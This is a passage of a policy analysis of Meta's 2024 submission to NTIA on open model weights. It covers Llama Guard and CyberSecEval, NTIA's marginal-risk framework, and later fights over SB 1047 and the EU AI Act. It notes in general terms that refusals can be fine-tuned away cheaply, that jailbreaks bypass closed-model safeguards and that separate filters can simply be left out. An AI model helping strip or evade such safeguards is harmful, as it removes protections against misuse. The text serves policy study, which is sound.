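On page 3, Meta wrote that safeguards such as Llama Guard increase safety at the system level "when combined with our models". That qualification is accurate, because deployers do the combining. Meta then said that MLCommons and the open-source community were standardising these safeguards. On page 33, it described the MLCommons project more modestly, as aiming for a shared set of metrics and benchmarks for measuring risk, which falls short of an agreed standard for a filter.

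On page 14, Meta said it had tracked dozens of bug reports, requests and suggested improvements since releasing Llama 2, and that these had led to changes in "the next generation of models" and to better tools such as Purple Llama. This feedback is a benefit of openness, but changes to the next generation do not fix the copies of Llama 2 that people already have.

Meta described the tools most fully on page 32 of its submission. It said it believed CyberSecEval was "the most extensive cybersecurity safety benchmark to date", and that it had used the benchmark to find and reduce risks in Code Llama-Instruct, a model for programmers, before releasing it. It said this gave "good-faith actors" one of the safest coding assistants available. It described Llama Guard as a classifier for filtering inputs and outputs, and said other companies could use both tools in their own safety fine-tuning. Meta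 gave no figures for either tool, including how much Code Llama-Instruct had improved, how often Llama Guard misses harmful text or how many deployers had installed it.

Meta did give such figures for other projects. It reported that PyTorch, its free software for building models, had more than 2,400 contributors, and that more than 800 applicants had sought grants for socially useful applications of Llama 2. Llama Guard was less than four months old, so Meta may have had little adoption to report. Still, the share of deployers who run a filter would best show whether giving one away leads to responsible deployment.

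The mention on page 35 matters most because NTIA was asking there about model weights that cannot be recalled once released. Meta answered that it concentrates on assessing and mitigating risks before release, and afterwards relies partly on the open-source community to find problems. It uses what it learns to improve future models and the Purple Llama tools, which it can "rapidly deploy for developers to use as a part of the systems they operate". By "deploy", Meta means offering a new version to deployers, whom it calls "developers". Meta can publish an update quickly, but each deployer has to install it.

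Meta was less direct when answering NTIA's other question on safeguards, about how to reduce risks "in those cases where weights are widely available". It began with access controls and insider-threat detection, which protect weights before release. It then described research on privacy, watermarking and cryptography, and said that the results were not yet ready for products. The answer points to Llama Guard and CyberSecEval only through a closing cross-reference to the section that covers them. This was the obvious place for Meta to say that Llama Guard was its main safeguard for released weights, if it held that view.

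### What Meta conceded

Several of the facts that count against Meta's argument are in its own answers.

On page 14 Meta acknowledged that problems in open models can be harder to fix because the developer "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". This weakens the comparison Meta made elsewhere to open-source software, which it described as the gold standard in cybersecurity, crediting the open-source community with finding and fixing famous flaws such as Heartbleed. Public scrutiny makes software safer largely because once someone finds a flaw, developers can patch it and users can install the patch. People can also find flaws in a language model by examining it, but retraining is slower and old copies stay in use. Meta replied that attackers who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so the company that runs the model has to detect it alone. That is a real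 weakness of closed models, although the company can fix a flaw for everyone once it finds one.

On page 27, Meta also supported openness by quoting a much more sceptical paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). It quoted the paper's observation that safety research is often "limited by insufficient access to large, cutting-edge models". The paper's next sentence adds that open-sourcing "does alleviate these restrictions but is not necessary for all safety research". The paper argues that companies should not open-source some highly capable models, at least initially, and suggests giving vetted researchers special access instead. Meta quoted the paper accurately on researchers' access, but a reader of the submission would not guess the paper's conclusion.

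On page 16 Meta conceded that a "sophisticated and resourced developer" who has a model's code as well as its weights may remove the guardrails built into the model. The footnote cites two press articles whose headlines are about jailbreaking GPT models. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the articles are weak support for a point about modification. "Sophisticated and resourced" also makes removal sound harder than it did at the Senate forum six months earlier, where Tristan Harris said his team had done it for $800. Even if removal takes skill, one skilled person can do it and post the altered weights for everyone else.

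In an answer about privacy on page 18, Meta conceded that closed models have the advantage of prompt classification, which can spot attempts to extract personal information. It added that such system-level techniques "have yet to be made resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks". Meta's own Llama Guard is also a prompt classifier and may well share the weakness that Meta was criticising in closed providers' filters. A closed provider can at least watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account.

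In its broadest concession, on page 35 just before the mention of Purple Llama, Meta said it knew of no technical way to regain control of released weights that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. When NTIA asked later in its list what could reliably prevent weights from spreading or limit their end use, Meta referred it back to this answer. That leaves the licence, which forbids harmful uses but does not physically prevent them. Kapoor and colleagues observe that such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

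Meta thought malicious state and non-state actors would probably use both openly released weights and closed models to further their goals. On page 44 of its submission, it advised every developer, open or closed, to assume that bad actors could obtain its weights "and act accordingly". This is good advice, but a developer that follows it cannot rely on a filter and has to establish before release that the model would not be too dangerous without one.

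### Promoting a benchmark while opposing mandatory ones

Meta began its answer on evaluations, on page 29, by saying it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks". It repeated the point on the next page, and two pages later it presented CyberSecEval as a leading benchmark.

These positions are compatible, since a company can think its test is useful without wanting it written into law. Meta argued that mandatory benchmarks might be unreliable, would soon be out of date and could differ between governments, which would make models harder to compare. The known limits of CyberSecEval's first version give this caution some support, because a law that locked in that version would have been a poor one.

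Meta also accepted a later role for official standards. It urged NTIA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, so that "standard thresholds" could eventually apply. It suggested that sites hosting models could display whether a model had met accepted benchmarks. It also asked for federal legislation based on common standards, but opposed acting before those standards existed.

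Until then, however, Meta would choose the tests for its own models and decide which results were good enough and what to publish. The submission describes Meta's process at length. For example, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, took part in red-teaming Llama 2. But it gives no score or finding that would have stopped a release. The two senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in June 2023 had asked whether Meta had any such rule.

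Meta made a similar concession about safeguards. On pages 4 and 16 it wrote that further work was needed to establish benchmarks for the quality of existing safeguards in both open and closed models. Llama Guard is one of those safeguards, so by Meta's own account there was not yet an agreed way to tell how good it was. The filter also did not cover everything that Meta wanted evaluations to cover. On page 30 it listed defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections among the subjects that needed shared tests, and none of these had its own category in the first Llama Guard.

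### The best case for the tools

Most organisations that deploy Llama models are not trying to hurt anyone. Meta's examples from its grant programme include the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which was building a system to answer medical questions, and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, which wanted to match patients with clinical trials. Institutions like these have no reason to remove a model's safeguards and several reasons to add more. They may also be unable to use a closed service. Meta pointed out that local hosting keeps clinical data on a hospital's own machines. The hospital can run Llama Guard on those machines too. Without a free filter, such institutions may have to build their own or go without one.

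Building a filter and testing a system are both expensive. Meta's red team had labelled almost 14,000 examples to train the first Llama Guard, work that a small company could hardly repeat. Meta also cited an estimate of $10,000 to $85,000 for a single security exercise in which hired experts attack a system. When one large company pays for a dataset, a classifier and a benchmark and gives them away, thousands of smaller companies can build on them, including some that would otherwise have skipped the work.

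Filters are also easier to change than models, because a deployer can replace its copy of Llama Guard without changing the main model. Meta released a replacement, Llama Guard 2, three weeks after NTIA's deadline. The update didn't change the weights of Llama 2, but a hospital still running that model could use it to improve its protection. In this limited sense, system-level tools compensate for the lack of patches.

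A few intermediaries could spread such updates widely, because many deployers rent Llama models from cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure instead of running the weights themselves. Kapoor and colleagues note that hosting companies know which models their customers are using, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring or moderation with them. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also argues that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the model. For phishing, the choke point might be an email provider. For a customer-service chatbot, it might be the company that hosts the model, which could install a tool such as Llama Guard.

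*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which appeared two months after Meta's submission, goes further and argues that voluntary commitments and best practices can largely mitigate many of the risks of open models. This is plausible for harms that deployers also want to avoid, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a distressed customer, but less so for harms that a deployer intends. Seger and colleagues point out that developers cannot make users install a fix, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have an incentive not to install it. Even a well-meaning deployer may never hear of an update or get round to installing it.

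If Meta was right that comparable weights would spread anyway, the tools are more valuable, because more deployers will run models that come without a filter. That is a good reason to publish Llama Guard, but it leaves open whether Meta should also publish the next, more capable model.

### Which steps the tools support

The tools support the claim that Meta equips deployers to act responsibly. Llama Guard and CyberSecEval were free, and a competent team could use them. They improved on the documents and reporting channels that Meta had described to the British government five months earlier. However, Meta offered NTIA no evidence of how much protection the tools added.

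The tools also give some support to aiming policy at deployment. A rule about how companies deploy models is more reasonable if the means of complying are cheap and easy to find. But the tools would support a stricter version of that policy just as well. A government could, for example, require companies that offer chatbots to the public to filter inputs and outputs, and a free filter would make that easier. Meta accepted some duties in principle, including a minimum obligation on all developers to address privacy risks, but it advised the government to build consensus around voluntary initiatives "rather than look to implement hard law at this time".

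The tools provide no evidence for the claims about the spread of weights and the insecurity of closed models, because a filter doesn't measure how soon Alibaba will match OpenAI or how well Google protects its secrets.

The tools also do not justify minimal restrictions, even if they equip deployers well. That conclusion depends on a premise Meta did not state, that deployers who refuse the tools can do little additional harm with the weights. A more accurate version of Llama Guard would not support this premise, because these deployers do not run it. CyberSecEval is somewhat more relevant, since a developer can use it before release. But its tests for insecure code concern honest programmers, and its cyberattack test measures whether a model agrees to help. Someone with the weights may be able to train the model not to refuse.

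Evidence of what the model can do for an attacker without its refusals, compared with a search engine or a closed model, could support the premise. Meta had done some work of this kind. It had told the British government about weapons tests, and on page 31 it mentioned such tests for Llama 2 and said outside experts were helping it prepare for future releases. It did not tell NTIA what the tests had found.

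## July 2024: what NTIA and other commenters made of the argument

NTIA published the report that came out of the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models. This was close to what Meta had asked for. But NTIA based its advice on a lack of evidence about the risks, and it said deployers' safeguards mainly prevent harms that deployers want to avoid.

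### The consultation and the result

NTIA counted 332 comments and held two public events. The Open Source Initiative, in its roundup *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, gives the number of comments as 362. In April, NTIA (2024) had reported only that there were more than 300.

NTIA's conclusions were advisory. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) that the agency does not make policy.

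NTIA considered three approaches: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. On page 40 it wrote that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were appropriate now or that they never would be. It added that a ban would make this evidence harder to gather by limiting what researchers, companies and regulators could learn about the technology.

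Under the hands-off approach, which NTIA rejected, the government would depend on companies and researchers to find ways of detecting and reducing risks. Purple Llama is meant to do this work. NTIA thought the approach would leave the government less able to understand the risks or develop mitigations. But it noted that several developers had published frameworks for managing risk, and that these could become a basis for industry norms. The two it cited came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their main models closed.

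Supporters of openness could still treat the result as a win. In a press release, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring. The title of its fact sheet from the same day (NTIA, 2024) put monitoring first. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) put the support for openness in its headline but also reported NTIA's warning that marginal risks and benefits are extremely difficult to quantify. New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the report in a statement titled *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). New America had earlier found Meta's Responsible Use Guide thoughtful but too vague.

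### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions, which appear on pages 10 and 11:

1. It differs in size between dual-use models with widely available weights and dual-use models without them.
2. It is greater for dual-use models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
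3. It comes from models whose weights will become available in future, over and above the weights that are already public.

Phishing, an example Meta had used, illustrates the test. Suppose a new open model writes convincing fraudulent emails. If closed models write them just as readily, the risk fails the first condition. If a much smaller model does equally well, the risk fails the second. If people can already download a comparable model, the risk fails the third. Only harm that remains after all three comparisons counts towards a case for restricting the new model. NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to proposals for restricting weights, since nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

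Meta had compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, which roughly covers the first two conditions. The third makes evidence much harder to find. NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that companies have already released, and that their findings reveal little about more capable successors. The government might therefore get the evidence to justify restricting a model only after its release. Evidence of safety has the same limit. Even if Llama Guard had an excellent record on Llama 2, the government would learn little from it about the risks of publishing a far more capable model.

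NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. At the Senate forum, Zuckerberg had replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. By NTIA's reasoning, that might show that restricting open weights would achieve little, but not that the model was safe.

The second condition depends partly on model size, which NTIA acknowledged is a poor guide. People make fake sexual images with models well below 10 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B is too small to meet the definition, but on several benchmarks it outperforms Llama 2 70B, which NTIA treated as meeting it. NTIA therefore recommended that officials also consider other factors, including the training data, the tasks a model can perform and how many people use it.

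### Collecting, evaluating and acting on evidence

NTIA proposed a cycle in which the government would first collect evidence through research and audits, making the audits compulsory where appropriate. Audits of the most capable closed models were especially important, because those models' abilities are a good indication of what open models will be able to do later. For each serious risk, officials would choose indicators to watch and thresholds that would prompt them to consider a response.

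The government would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, it could restrict access to certain models or take other measures.

NTIA also wanted the government to decide which dual-use models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights, and to make the results public where possible. Meta had told NTIA that requiring specific measurements and benchmarks was premature. NTIA did not name a benchmark either, but it was more willing than Meta to let the government choose which models need testing.

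The appendix includes an example that NTIA offered to illustrate the method, not to propose particular thresholds. In it, the risk is that AI enables more people to build a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise a person needs with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult, and where the person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could build the weapon, and the materials were heavily regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing. If a specialised master's degree were enough, and a specialist supplier could sell the materials without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials.

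The only other measure in the grid is security controls on fine-tuning closed models through their interfaces. The grid does not include filters that deployers install, which would not hinder someone running the model themselves to build a weapon.

NTIA's main advice was to leave weights unrestricted and monitor the risks, but it acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The government could leave weights unrestricted by doing nothing, but monitoring would require money, specialist staff and access to companies' models.

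### Why NTIA doubted safeguards on open weights

The executive order's definition of a dual-use model, which NTIA reproduced on page 6, covers a model even if it comes with technical safeguards against unsafe uses. Meta therefore could not take a Llama model out of the category by supplying Llama Guard with it. This rule came from the order and was not an NTIA finding. Being in the category did not restrict the release of a model's weights, but the definition made the model's capabilities the starting point, regardless of its safeguards.

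On page 14, NTIA wrote that people with access to the weights can strip out safeguards such as content filters, blocklists and prompt shields. An endnote says content filters stop prohibited material from being returned to the user, and a deployer can use Llama Guard for this. NTIA called all of these "built-in safeguards", but Llama Guard is a separate filter that a user can simply leave out, so NTIA's point applies to it even more strongly than to trained refusals. As evidence that refusals can be removed, NTIA cited an experiment that undid Llama 2's safety training for less than $200.

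NTIA accepted that people can also bypass the safeguards on closed models, with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning through an interface. But the operator of a closed model can respond, for example by moderating the data that customers send or by adding safety material during fine-tuning. NTIA wrote that the same methods "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights.

In the endnote to that sentence, NTIA cited the paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on open-sourcing highly capable models. Four months earlier, Meta had quoted a remark from the same paper that limited access holds back safety research, but had left out the part of the paper's argument that NTIA used.

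Meta had also described closed models as offering an "illusion of security". NTIA was more cautious, writing that researchers still knew little about which safeguards work better than others, and that the protections available to closed models might turn out to add a good deal of security.

On page 14, NTIA identified only one mitigation for open models that might work, which was changing the weights before release. It cited two papers on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If unlearning works, the model cannot give a dangerous answer even to someone who has trained away its refusals. That would make it better suited to stopping malicious downloaders than anything in Purple Llama, though attackers may be able to teach the model the missing knowledge again. NTIA quoted a submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that described a similar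 case. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model for biological design, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

### Where deployers' safeguards earned credit

NTIA was more optimistic about unintended harms. On page 17, it wrote that harms from a company accidentally introducing a security flaw into a product by building it on an open model are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends. It took this distinction from the May 2024 response of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect American computer networks.

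CISA argued that the creators and deployers of open models can reduce harms by building in protections. It also thought that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models that outsiders cannot audit. CISA's position is the best support in the report for tools such as Code Shield, which stops insecure code from reaching a company's product. It also supports Llama Guard when the deployer is, for example, a bank, but not when the deployer intends to commit a crime.

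On page 18, NTIA came closest to Meta's own explanation for leaving filters to deployers. It wrote that designing guardrails for a general-purpose model is an abstract task, and that a company with a specific use for the model can design better ones. It gave the example of a therapy chatbot, whose builder could filter out content harmful to mental health that a general-purpose developer might not think of. Llama Guard suits this work well because deployers can edit its categories.

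NTIA listed this as a benefit of open weights, but only part of it would meet NTIA's first condition. A company that builds a therapy chatbot on a closed model can also run its own filter on the messages going in and out. Open weights let it retrain the model itself as well.

NTIA also wrote, on page 46, that in many cases the most effective risk reduction will happen downstream of the weights. Its examples mostly differ in kind from the therapy filter, so the sentence supports Meta's request to focus policy on deployment less clearly than it seems to when read alone. The table compares NTIA's examples with the filter; the second and third columns are inferences from how each measure works.

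| Measure | Who would probably carry it out | Does it need the cooperation of the person running the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on dangerous physical materials | Governments and suppliers | No |
| Moderation of illegal or abusive content | Online platforms | No, once someone posts the content |
| Better filters for targeted phishing emails | Email providers | No |
| Designs that highlight possible misinformation | Companies that run apps and websites | Only if the warning appears in the model's own app |
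| Limited access to datasets on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Whoever holds the data | No |
| Support for victims of AI-generated harms | Governments and charities | No |
| A content filter on a therapy chatbot | The deployer | Yes |

The email filters and content moderation do check text or images, but on the recipient's side, so they can work against people who would never install Llama Guard. On this point NTIA agreed with what Meta had written about multifactor authentication, but that part of Meta's case does not depend on Purple Llama.

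When NTIA discussed intervening downstream, it cited *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor is also the lead author of the paper on marginal risk that Meta had relied on. NTIA and Meta evidently drew on some of the same academic work, so a similarity between their positions is not evidence that NTIA took the idea from Meta.

### What NTIA cited from Meta

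NTIA's endnotes cite Meta's submission twice, and neither citation concerns safeguards. Note 30 lists Meta with 16 other commenters who supported an analysis of marginal risk, including Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Note 32 concerns the lag between closed and open models, and there NTIA cited Meta as a dissenting voice. Several commenters had given estimates:

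- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours regulation, put the lag at about a year and a half.
- Unlearn.AI, a company, put it at six months to a year.
- Stability AI, which makes open models, wrote that Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months, while an earlier open model had needed about 28 months to approach GPT-2.

Meta had replied that no general estimate was possible, and Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI also doubted that anyone could predict the lag reliably. NTIA gave only the range "within months or years" and recommended that the government measure the lag. The estimates are also based on past models. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), a submission from an expert at the think tank CNAS, suggested that rising costs and secrecy could lengthen the lag in future. If so, a restriction could provide more time than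 the 2024 estimates imply, and Meta's claim that comparable weights would spread anyway would be less persuasive.

Neither the endnotes nor the chapters on public safety and on policy options mention Purple Llama, Llama Guard or CyberSecEval. The tools would have fitted in some passages. On page 17, NTIA wrote that organisations had published cyber-defence toolkits and set up open-source collaborations. Note 71 cites an article on open-source AI security tools from Wiz, a security company, and another on the AI Exchange run by OWASP, a software security organisation. On page 18, NTIA mentioned open-source auditing tools and cited a Mozilla project.

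NTIA quoted MLCommons, the consortium that Meta was working with on Purple Llama, to show that open weights had helped researchers develop benchmarks. MLCommons named five widely used benchmarks, but not CyberSecEval. CyberSecEval was less than four months old when the comment period closed, and NTIA was surveying a whole field, not reviewing products, so the report's omissions don't amount to a judgement that the tools were poor. But Meta cannot cite these parts of the report as an endorsement of the tools.

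NTIA paid more attention to what people had done with Meta's models. It credited Llama 2 with enabling research on training models with human feedback, and noted that leading laboratories, which the supporting endnote identifies as Chinese, had built models on Llama 2's architecture and training process. On page 16, it wrote that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials, citing a press report on findings by the security company CrowdStrike. In another endnote, NTIA described the same case more firmly, as something Llama 2 had already done.

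### How other submissions treated safeguards

Most of the commenters NTIA quoted on safeguards were not discussing Purple Llama, but they had views on who should operate safeguards. CISA, like Meta, wanted deployers to do part of this work. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supported openness but focused more on the platforms that distribute models. In a passage NTIA quoted, GitHub argued that people find models mainly through online platforms, and that monitoring this ecosystem could help guide and apply mitigations. A platform can, for example, hide a dangerous model or add a warning.

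Hugging Face, the largest platform for open models, argued that the risks of open weights are in most cases broadly similar to those of any other part of a software system, and depend just as much on context. This argument supports leaving safeguards to the people who know the context. But NTIA also quoted Hugging Face acknowledging that people can pass weights directly to one another, outside any platform and without any control over access.

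The Reason Foundation was closer to Meta on policy. It wanted government to work with industry to standardise AI detection and evaluation systems and deploy them "in appropriate areas". A shared benchmark such as CyberSecEval would fit that description. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, looked at incentives, covering software liability and a "certification and testing safe harbor for open foundation models". A safe harbour normally gives a company some legal protection if it meets certain standards. That protection could give developers a reason to test their models, which a free benchmark does not provide by itself.

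Two other commenters wanted the organisation that runs a closed model to operate the safeguards. The Transformative Futures Institute, a research group, recommended offering access through an interface so that developers could keep blocking or filtering dangerous content. It wanted the same kind of filter that Meta was giving away, but placed where users could not remove it.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this comparison. NTIA also concluded from the case, less conveniently for OpenAI, that hostile governments may use closed models even when open ones are available.

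Sceptics of open release put the main safeguard earlier, in the decision whether to publish. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, neither of which relies on a filter. Anthony Barrett, who researches AI risk, wrote that people can remove developers' safeguards relatively easily once they have the weights. According to NTIA, he recommended that developers first offer controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. This would let a developer observe real use while it could still withdraw the model.

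Some doubts came from organisations that had worked with Meta. Microsoft, which Meta had named as a partner when it launched Purple Llama, warned in its submission that "mitigations will fail" even when the developers of models and applications take all reasonable precautions. The Partnership on AI, whose release guidance Meta had helped to produce and had recommended to NTIA, pointed out that publishing weights is irreversible and that monitoring their use afterwards is difficult. NTIA cited the Partnership's comment to explain how developers give up control when they release a model.

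### Agreement with Meta's conclusion

Several commenters agreed with Meta about restrictions for reasons unrelated to filters. GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also did not want export controls on dual-use models yet, but it considered the biological risks grave enough for the government to prepare such controls in advance. That position does not suggest confidence in voluntary safeguards. NTIA's recommendation is closer to Johns Hopkins's position than to Meta's.

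NTIA accepted some of Meta's premises. It agreed that if other countries published comparable weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. It also wrote on page 15 that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet. That supports what Zuckerberg had argued at the Senate forum, but it describes only what models could do in mid-2024. NTIA immediately added that future models might be different, especially if they became better at reasoning through several steps or learned from specialised data.

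These premises can justify leaving weights unrestricted even if no deployer ever installs Llama Guard. Meta's argument that it equips deployers to act responsibly was a separate reason, and NTIA accepted it only for harms that the deployer wants to prevent. Otherwise, NTIA relied on how little anyone knew about future models, so its advice could change. If testers found that a new model gave amateurs substantial help with a weapon, NTIA's framework would have the government consider restricting the weights, no matter how good the filters for deployers had become.

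## July 2024 to December 2026: the argument before other lawmakers, and Meta's change of release policy

Mark Zuckerberg named Llama Guard in a public letter defending open release, a week before NTIA recommended leaving open weights unrestricted while monitoring the risks. In August 2026 he defended open release again, in an essay of more than 6,500 words, but did not name any of the Purple Llama tools. Between the letter and the essay, Meta opposed a California bill, refused to sign a European code of practice and released a flagship model without its weights. The tools became less central to Meta's case as the company relied more on arguments about competition with China and on the idea that widely shared AI keeps the powerful in check.

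### The 2024 letter and its claim for Llama Guard

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) on 23 July, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Much of the letter is a business case. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix. He wrote that companies wanted to adapt their own models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta also didn't want another company to control its access to AI, because Apple's rules had limited what it could build for phones.

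Zuckerberg distinguished intentional harm from unintentional harm, which a system causes without the people running it wanting it to, for instance by giving bad health advice. He expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine them, and he wrote that Llama with safety systems like Llama Guard "will likely be safer and more secure than closed models".

Zuckerberg's claim went further than Meta's submission to NTIA four months earlier, in which the company had said only that such safeguards make systems built on Llama safer. He offered no measurements to support the comparison. Operators of closed models also run filters for every customer, so a fair test would compare Llama and Llama Guard with a closed model and its filters.

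On intentional harm, Zuckerberg relied on testing before release and his earlier comparison with search engines, and did not cite Llama Guard. He wrote that a "balance of power" would become critical to safety once individuals could use AI to invent new kinds of harm. He argued that large institutions with more computing power could hold small-scale criminals in check, as Meta's own systems do on its social networks. As for hostile states, he thought closing American models would mostly disadvantage the United States and its allies, since spies could steal the weights anyway.

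The letter's claims about the tools are therefore more careful than some in Meta's submission to NTIA. When NTIA asked how anyone could regain control of released weights, Meta included Purple Llama in its answer. Llama Guard appears in the letter only as a tool for deployers who want to avoid harm, who are the ones it can help.

### California's bill and modified copies

California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical weapon that causes mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required them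 to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

These duties extended to modified copies, which the bill called covered model derivatives. If someone downloaded a covered model and spent $200 training away its refusals, the result would still count as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care beforehand to keep such copies from enabling a critical harm. Responsibility passed to the person who retrained the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

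Wiener amended the bill to meet some objections from supporters of open models. The final version required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the baseline Zuckerberg had proposed.

Meta opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener in June 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, argued that the bill would deter open release by exposing developers to legal liability and that it relied on standards that did not yet exist. Meta had also made the second point to NTIA, calling mandatory benchmarks premature.

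The liability objection has some merit, because a developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with its weights, and a cautious company might keep them private to avoid the risk. But the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack will not comply with duties placed on deployers, so the developer is one of the few parties a legislature can usefully regulate to prevent such attacks.

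Purple Llama would have helped a developer only to a limited extent under this bill, since most of the critical harms involve people who would run the model without a filter. To show reasonable care, a developer would have needed evidence of what its model could do after someone had modified it. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but it could have covered a larger successor.

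Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

Newsom's second objection resembles Meta's request to focus on deployment. The first suits Meta less well, because Meta publishes many small models. Neither objection depends on whether safety tools for open models work. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It did not revive the duty of care for modified copies.

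### The European exemption and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts open models from some of its paperwork. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to businesses that build on them. Article 53 lifts both duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The provider still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

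A model loses this exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was well above the Act's threshold. Providers must test such models, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

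Recital 104 of the Act states that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from these duties. Recital 112 adds that measures needed for compliance may be harder to implement once a model is public. Meta had conceded much the same to NTIA when it wrote that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches.

Meta's licence was another obstacle to the open-source exemption. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users. The Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so even a smaller Llama model probably didn't qualify. The dispute over whether Meta should call Llama "open source" therefore had legal consequences in Europe.

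Releasing Llama Guard with a model could matter when a provider has to show how it reduces systemic risk, though it affects neither the licence nor the amount of computing used in training. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies do this. Its examples of safety mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and offering tools that other parties can use to reduce the risk, both of which Purple Llama provides.

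Under the Code, mitigations should also withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and take account of how the provider distributes the model. A filter downloaded separately is unlikely to meet this standard when the attacker is the one deploying the model.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, called for a delay to the Act. He also warned that overreach would hold back the development and use of advanced models in Europe. He did not mention any of Meta's safety tools.

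The fine-tuning requirement would have been hard for a company that publishes weights to meet, and it may have contributed to Meta's decision, though Kaplan did not give it as a reason. Mistral, a French company that also publishes weights, signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

### Washington after Executive Order 14110

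In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the requirement that developers of dual-use foundation models report their safety tests to the government. Those reports could have supplied some of the evidence that NTIA wanted to collect. Three days later Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for American leadership in AI, and the White House asked the public for suggestions.

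In its March 2025 submission, Meta presented open models chiefly as essential to winning the AI race against China. It also asked the administration to affirm that training models on publicly available data is fair use under copyright law. Meta had already appealed to the national interest in its case to NTIA, and this was an obvious argument to put first to a new administration more interested in competition than in monitoring.

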